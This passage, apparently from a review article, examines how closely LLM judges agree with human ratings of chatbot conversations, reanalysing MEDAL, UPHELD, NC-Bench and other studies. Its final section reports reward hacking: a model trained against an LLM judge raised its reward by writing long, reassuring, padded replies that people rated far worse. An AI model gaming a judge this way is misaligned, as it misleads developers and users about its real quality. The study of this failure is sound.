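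A lower correlation on newer dialogues therefore does not necessarily mean that the judge rates them less accurately. By the same formula, the correlation could fall from 0.71 on FED to 0.38 on SODA with errors of the same size if SODA's spread of quality were about 41% of FED's. Researchers could test this explanation by reporting the standard deviation of the human ratings and the size of the judge's errors along with each correlation.

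Even if the explanation is right, the judge's scores would still be a poor guide for a developer choosing between two good chatbots. The explanation also doesn't account for the coherence result, in which GPT-4 missed ten of the twelve incoherent dialogues. Recall depends only on the faulty dialogues, so adding good ones doesn't lower it.

### Eight newer chatbots in six languages

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025), in *MEDAL*, built a larger test in three stages:

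1. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 played users with assigned personalities, moods and situations, and talked to eight open chatbots with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations were in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. After filtering, 35,927 remained.
2. GPT-4.1 rated the overall quality of every conversation and checked it for eight kinds of fault, such as a lack of empathy.
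3. Using GPT-4.1's ratings, the researchers selected 100 conversations in each language for people to judge. Two annotators judged each conversation, except in German and Spanish, which had only one annotator each.

Six models then judged the 600 conversations, with the annotators' guidelines as their prompt. These are the correlations for overall quality:

| Judge | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
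| GPT-4.1 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| o3 | 0.453 | 0.398 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.408 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.398 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.346 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.268 | 0.297 |

GPT-4.1 leads on Spearman correlation and o3 on Pearson, but this reversal may be a misprint. The Spearman figures for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 match, to four decimal places, the Pearson figures for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respectively. Three such coincidences are very unlikely, so someone probably copied figures into the wrong rows. Even if the figures are right, o3's Pearson lead of 0.006 is far too small to matter.

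These correlations are lower than on earlier datasets, as Mendonça and colleagues emphasise, but not obviously lower than a person would achieve. Agreement between annotators on overall quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English and averaged 0.38. If we treat 0.38 as the reliability of one annotator, a third person of the same reliability would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the average of the other two. GPT-4.1 and o3 achieved roughly that, although the comparison is inexact because German and Spanish had only one annotator each.

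The judges did worse at finding particular faults. Even the best models had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting lack of empathy, lack of common sense and irrelevance. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.2 on the first two. In one English conversation, a user asked for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked whether the user had seen any numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 and praised it for addressing the user's questions. People gave it 3.5 because it had not answered.

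*MEDAL* also reports F1 for recognising conversations without a fault, which was above 0.8 for every model. That score is easy to reach, because a judge that never flags a fault scores 0.95 if the fault occurs in 10% of conversations.

How far the models fall short of people depends on the fault. When two annotators mark a fault as present or absent, the F1 score between them follows almost exactly from alpha and the average share *p* of conversations that they mark:

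F1 = *α* + *p*(1 − *α*)

Averaged over the four languages that had two annotators, alpha was 0.56 for common sense, 0.45 for empathy and 0.35 for relevance. If annotators marked each of these faults in 10% of conversations, the F1 score between two people would be about 0.60, 0.51 and 0.42 respectively. The best models would then be clearly worse than people at noticing a lack of common sense, but perhaps only slightly worse at noticing irrelevance. Annotators agreed most on factual errors, at 0.74 to 0.84, and the models also did well on these.

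The way the conversations were chosen probably favours GPT-4.1. Suppose 100 conversations lack empathy and a judge detects 40 of them, a recall of 40%. If a test set takes its examples of poor empathy only from those 40, the same judge will have a recall near 100% on it. *MEDAL*'s selection was less extreme, because it included conversations that GPT-4.1 had passed, and people sometimes found faults in them. But it still contains too many faults that GPT-4.1 can detect, and the researchers acknowledge that these may be the easiest ones. It also contains too many of GPT-4.1's false alarms, which lowers GPT-4.1's precision.

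Selecting conversations for faults also makes every judge's F1 score higher than it would be in ordinary use. For example, a judge that detects half of all faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has an F1 score of 0.59 if 20% of conversations are faulty, but 0.25 if only 2% are, because most of its flags are then false alarms. In GPT-4.1's ratings of the full collection, most kinds of fault occurred in fewer than 5% of conversations in most languages.

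*MEDAL* notes that its chatbots were also weaker than the best ones of their time. Its simulated users were too cooperative to be fully realistic. A real user who gets no answer may complain, which would help a judge notice the fault.

### Dialogues by professional writers

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, avoided simulated users by hiring writers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The writers produced conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone, cancelling a subscription or solving a mathematics problem. At each turn, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote their own version of the next line. Five annotators compared every version with the writer's line, without knowing which was which, and answered three questions:

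- **Content:** does it give the same information, on a scale of 1 to 5?
- **Style:** does it sound like the same person, on a three-step scale?
- **Reasonableness:** is it a reasonable way to continue, yes or no?

The resulting dataset, UPHELD, is large, but the paper gives its size inconsistently. The abstract mentions more than 36,000 annotations, while the detailed description gives 30,715 responses with five sets of ratings each, or about 153,600 in total. The experiments on evaluators use a subset of 756 rated responses. These are some of the correlations with people's ratings:

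| Evaluator | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Similarity of text vectors | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Linear regression on all evaluators | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Random forest on all evaluators | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

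Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. The table is poor evidence for that, because the content and style ratings measure how closely a response resembles the writer's. In one example, a user asks how much money Janet has after some transactions. The writer's line gives the answer, $3.50, and offers an explanation. The model's line explains each step and reaches the same answer. An annotator considered the model's line reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest rating for style. A judge of dialogue quality could justifiably rate it highly.

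As expected, the similarity of text vectors predicts these ratings well, because it directly compares the response with the writer's line. A developer can't use it on a new conversation, which has no writer's line.

The judges were at a further disadvantage because none of their four prompts asks about style or reasonableness. Three ask whether the two lines convey the same information or response, and the fourth asks whether the response seems natural and human. However, giving the judges the annotators' own instructions did not help, with correlations of 0.36 for content, 0.21 for style and 0.08 for reasonableness. The low figure for reasonableness may partly reflect restriction of range, since people found well over 80% of every model's responses reasonable. The paper doesn't name the model behind the judges, so we can't tell how much a better one would improve the results.

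The last two rows of the table come from what the paper calls a "Mixture-of-Judges". These are statistical models, not a panel of LLM judges as the name suggests. They learn to predict people's ratings from the scores of all the evaluators, including word overlap and the similarity of text vectors. A random forest does this by averaging the predictions of many decision trees.

The abstract reports an improvement in correlation of about 30%. The random forest's gain over the best single evaluator is 9% for content and 49% for style, an average of 29%. Its gain over the best LLM judge is 58% for content and 74% for style. These percentages are rough because the paper uses different coefficients for different kinds of score.

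The random forest's advantage did not carry over to other conversations. Subasic and colleagues collected the same kinds of rating for responses to Topical-Chat conversations and to prompts from Chatbot Arena. Without retraining, the random forest's correlation for content fell from 0.63 to 0.32 on Topical-Chat and 0.23 on the Arena prompts. For style, it fell from 0.61 to 0.22 and 0.04. Linear regression transferred better for content, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.50, but on Topical-Chat the yes-or-no LLM judge did almost as well, at 0.57, without training on UPHELD. A combination of evaluators that closely fits one dataset's ratings can therefore be a poor choice for another dataset.

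The judges agreed with people more often when people agreed with one another. The yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' most common answer 76% of the time when only two of the five had given it, and 93% of the time when all five had. This is partly because some items were easier. Annotators agreed most about the responses that the researchers had added as checks, which were random lines and close paraphrases of the writer's line.

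### Why other recent checks disagree

Other studies from 2026 report anything from weak to almost perfect agreement between LLM judges and people. Much of the variation comes from what the judge has to decide.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a chatbot makes the right kind of move in a conversation. For example, if a user says "Got it" after an explanation, "Glad to help clarify!" passes, while explaining the same thing again fails. The judge, a 2024 model called Mistral Large, only has to name the type of move, and fixed rules then decide whether that type passes.

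They compared the judge with one human annotator on 60 responses, using Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance,

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

The judge and the annotator agreed on pass or fail for 95% of responses, with a kappa of 0.899. They agreed on the exact type of move 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.749. Kappa depends on the mix of responses. Moore and colleagues deliberately included many from the kinds of test that models often fail, so chance agreement was only about 50%. If 90% of responses had passed, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. The results are good evidence that a judge can recognise a well-defined move, but not that it can tell how good a conversation is. One annotator and 60 responses are also too few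 to establish the level of agreement precisely.

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell if a mathematics tutor had followed rules such as not solving the problem for the student. Claude also played the student and the tutor, and the tutor was instructed to break the rules about half the time. The judge was right in 84.4% of 3,145 decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 100% for a rule about emotional intelligence but 72% for one about adapting explanations to the student. In more than two-thirds of its errors, it reported a violation where there was none. Because the tutor was told to break the rules, its violations may have been easier to spot than a real tutor's mistakes. The test also compares the judge's decisions with the tutor's instructions, not with people's ratings of quality.

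Agreement is lower when the judge has to grade a quality that people define less precisely. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who became increasingly upset while defending bad behaviour. GPT-4o and three trained annotators rated 70 of these conversations from 1 to 10 on four aspects:

| Aspect | Spearman, GPT-4o with people | Reliability of the averaged human ratings |
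|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.652 | 0.720 |
| Respectful tone | 0.537 | 0.675 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.339 | 0.688 |

The human ratings were about equally reliable for all four aspects, so noise in them doesn't explain why GPT-4o did so much better on empathy than on ethical guidance. Its success with empathy doesn't necessarily contradict *MEDAL*, where judges often missed a lack of empathy in conversations that were mostly sound. The five chatbots in this study varied widely in quality. By GPT-4o's own ratings, the weakest, Cosmo-3B, averaged 4.2 for empathy and the best averaged 7.4. A judge can get a fair correlation from differences that large without finding the specific lapses it had to find in *MEDAL*.

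*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that agreement with people varied between aspects even with the same judge and the same 50 samples from DailyDialog. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared a model's prediction of what a person would say next with the real line. After much work on the prompts, its ratings had a correlation with people's of only 0.34 for whether the lines had the same intention and 0.35 for style, but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.57, so the order of the aspects is less certain than it looks.

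All the judges named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in late 2026 may agree with people more closely, but we can't infer from these figures by how much or on which aspects. Better judges could correlate less with human ratings if the chatbots they rate also improve, because the remaining differences in quality would be smaller.

### Chatbots trained to please a judge

A judge can also stop agreeing with people because of how developers use it. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the two aspects on which Claude had done best as the reward. Claude was too expensive to use as the judge during training, so they used another copy of the same Qwen model. Its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both aspects.

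That was weaker evidence than it may seem. If one judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with a second judge's, and the second judge's correlate at 0.5 with people's, the first judge's correlation with people can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

The rewards rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real human lines, without knowing which were which. Before training, the model's lines won 36.5% of the comparisons. After training with the judge, neither version's lines won any. Training the model directly on real human lines raised the figure to 47%, and a method that also rewarded useful reasoning reached 50%.

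The trained models had learned to write long replies full of needless reassurance, and sometimes offered several alternative lines in brackets. Few replies of this kind would have been in the sample the researchers first used to check the judges, so they could not tell from the correlations in that sample that a judge would reward them. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge might have delayed or reduced the problem.
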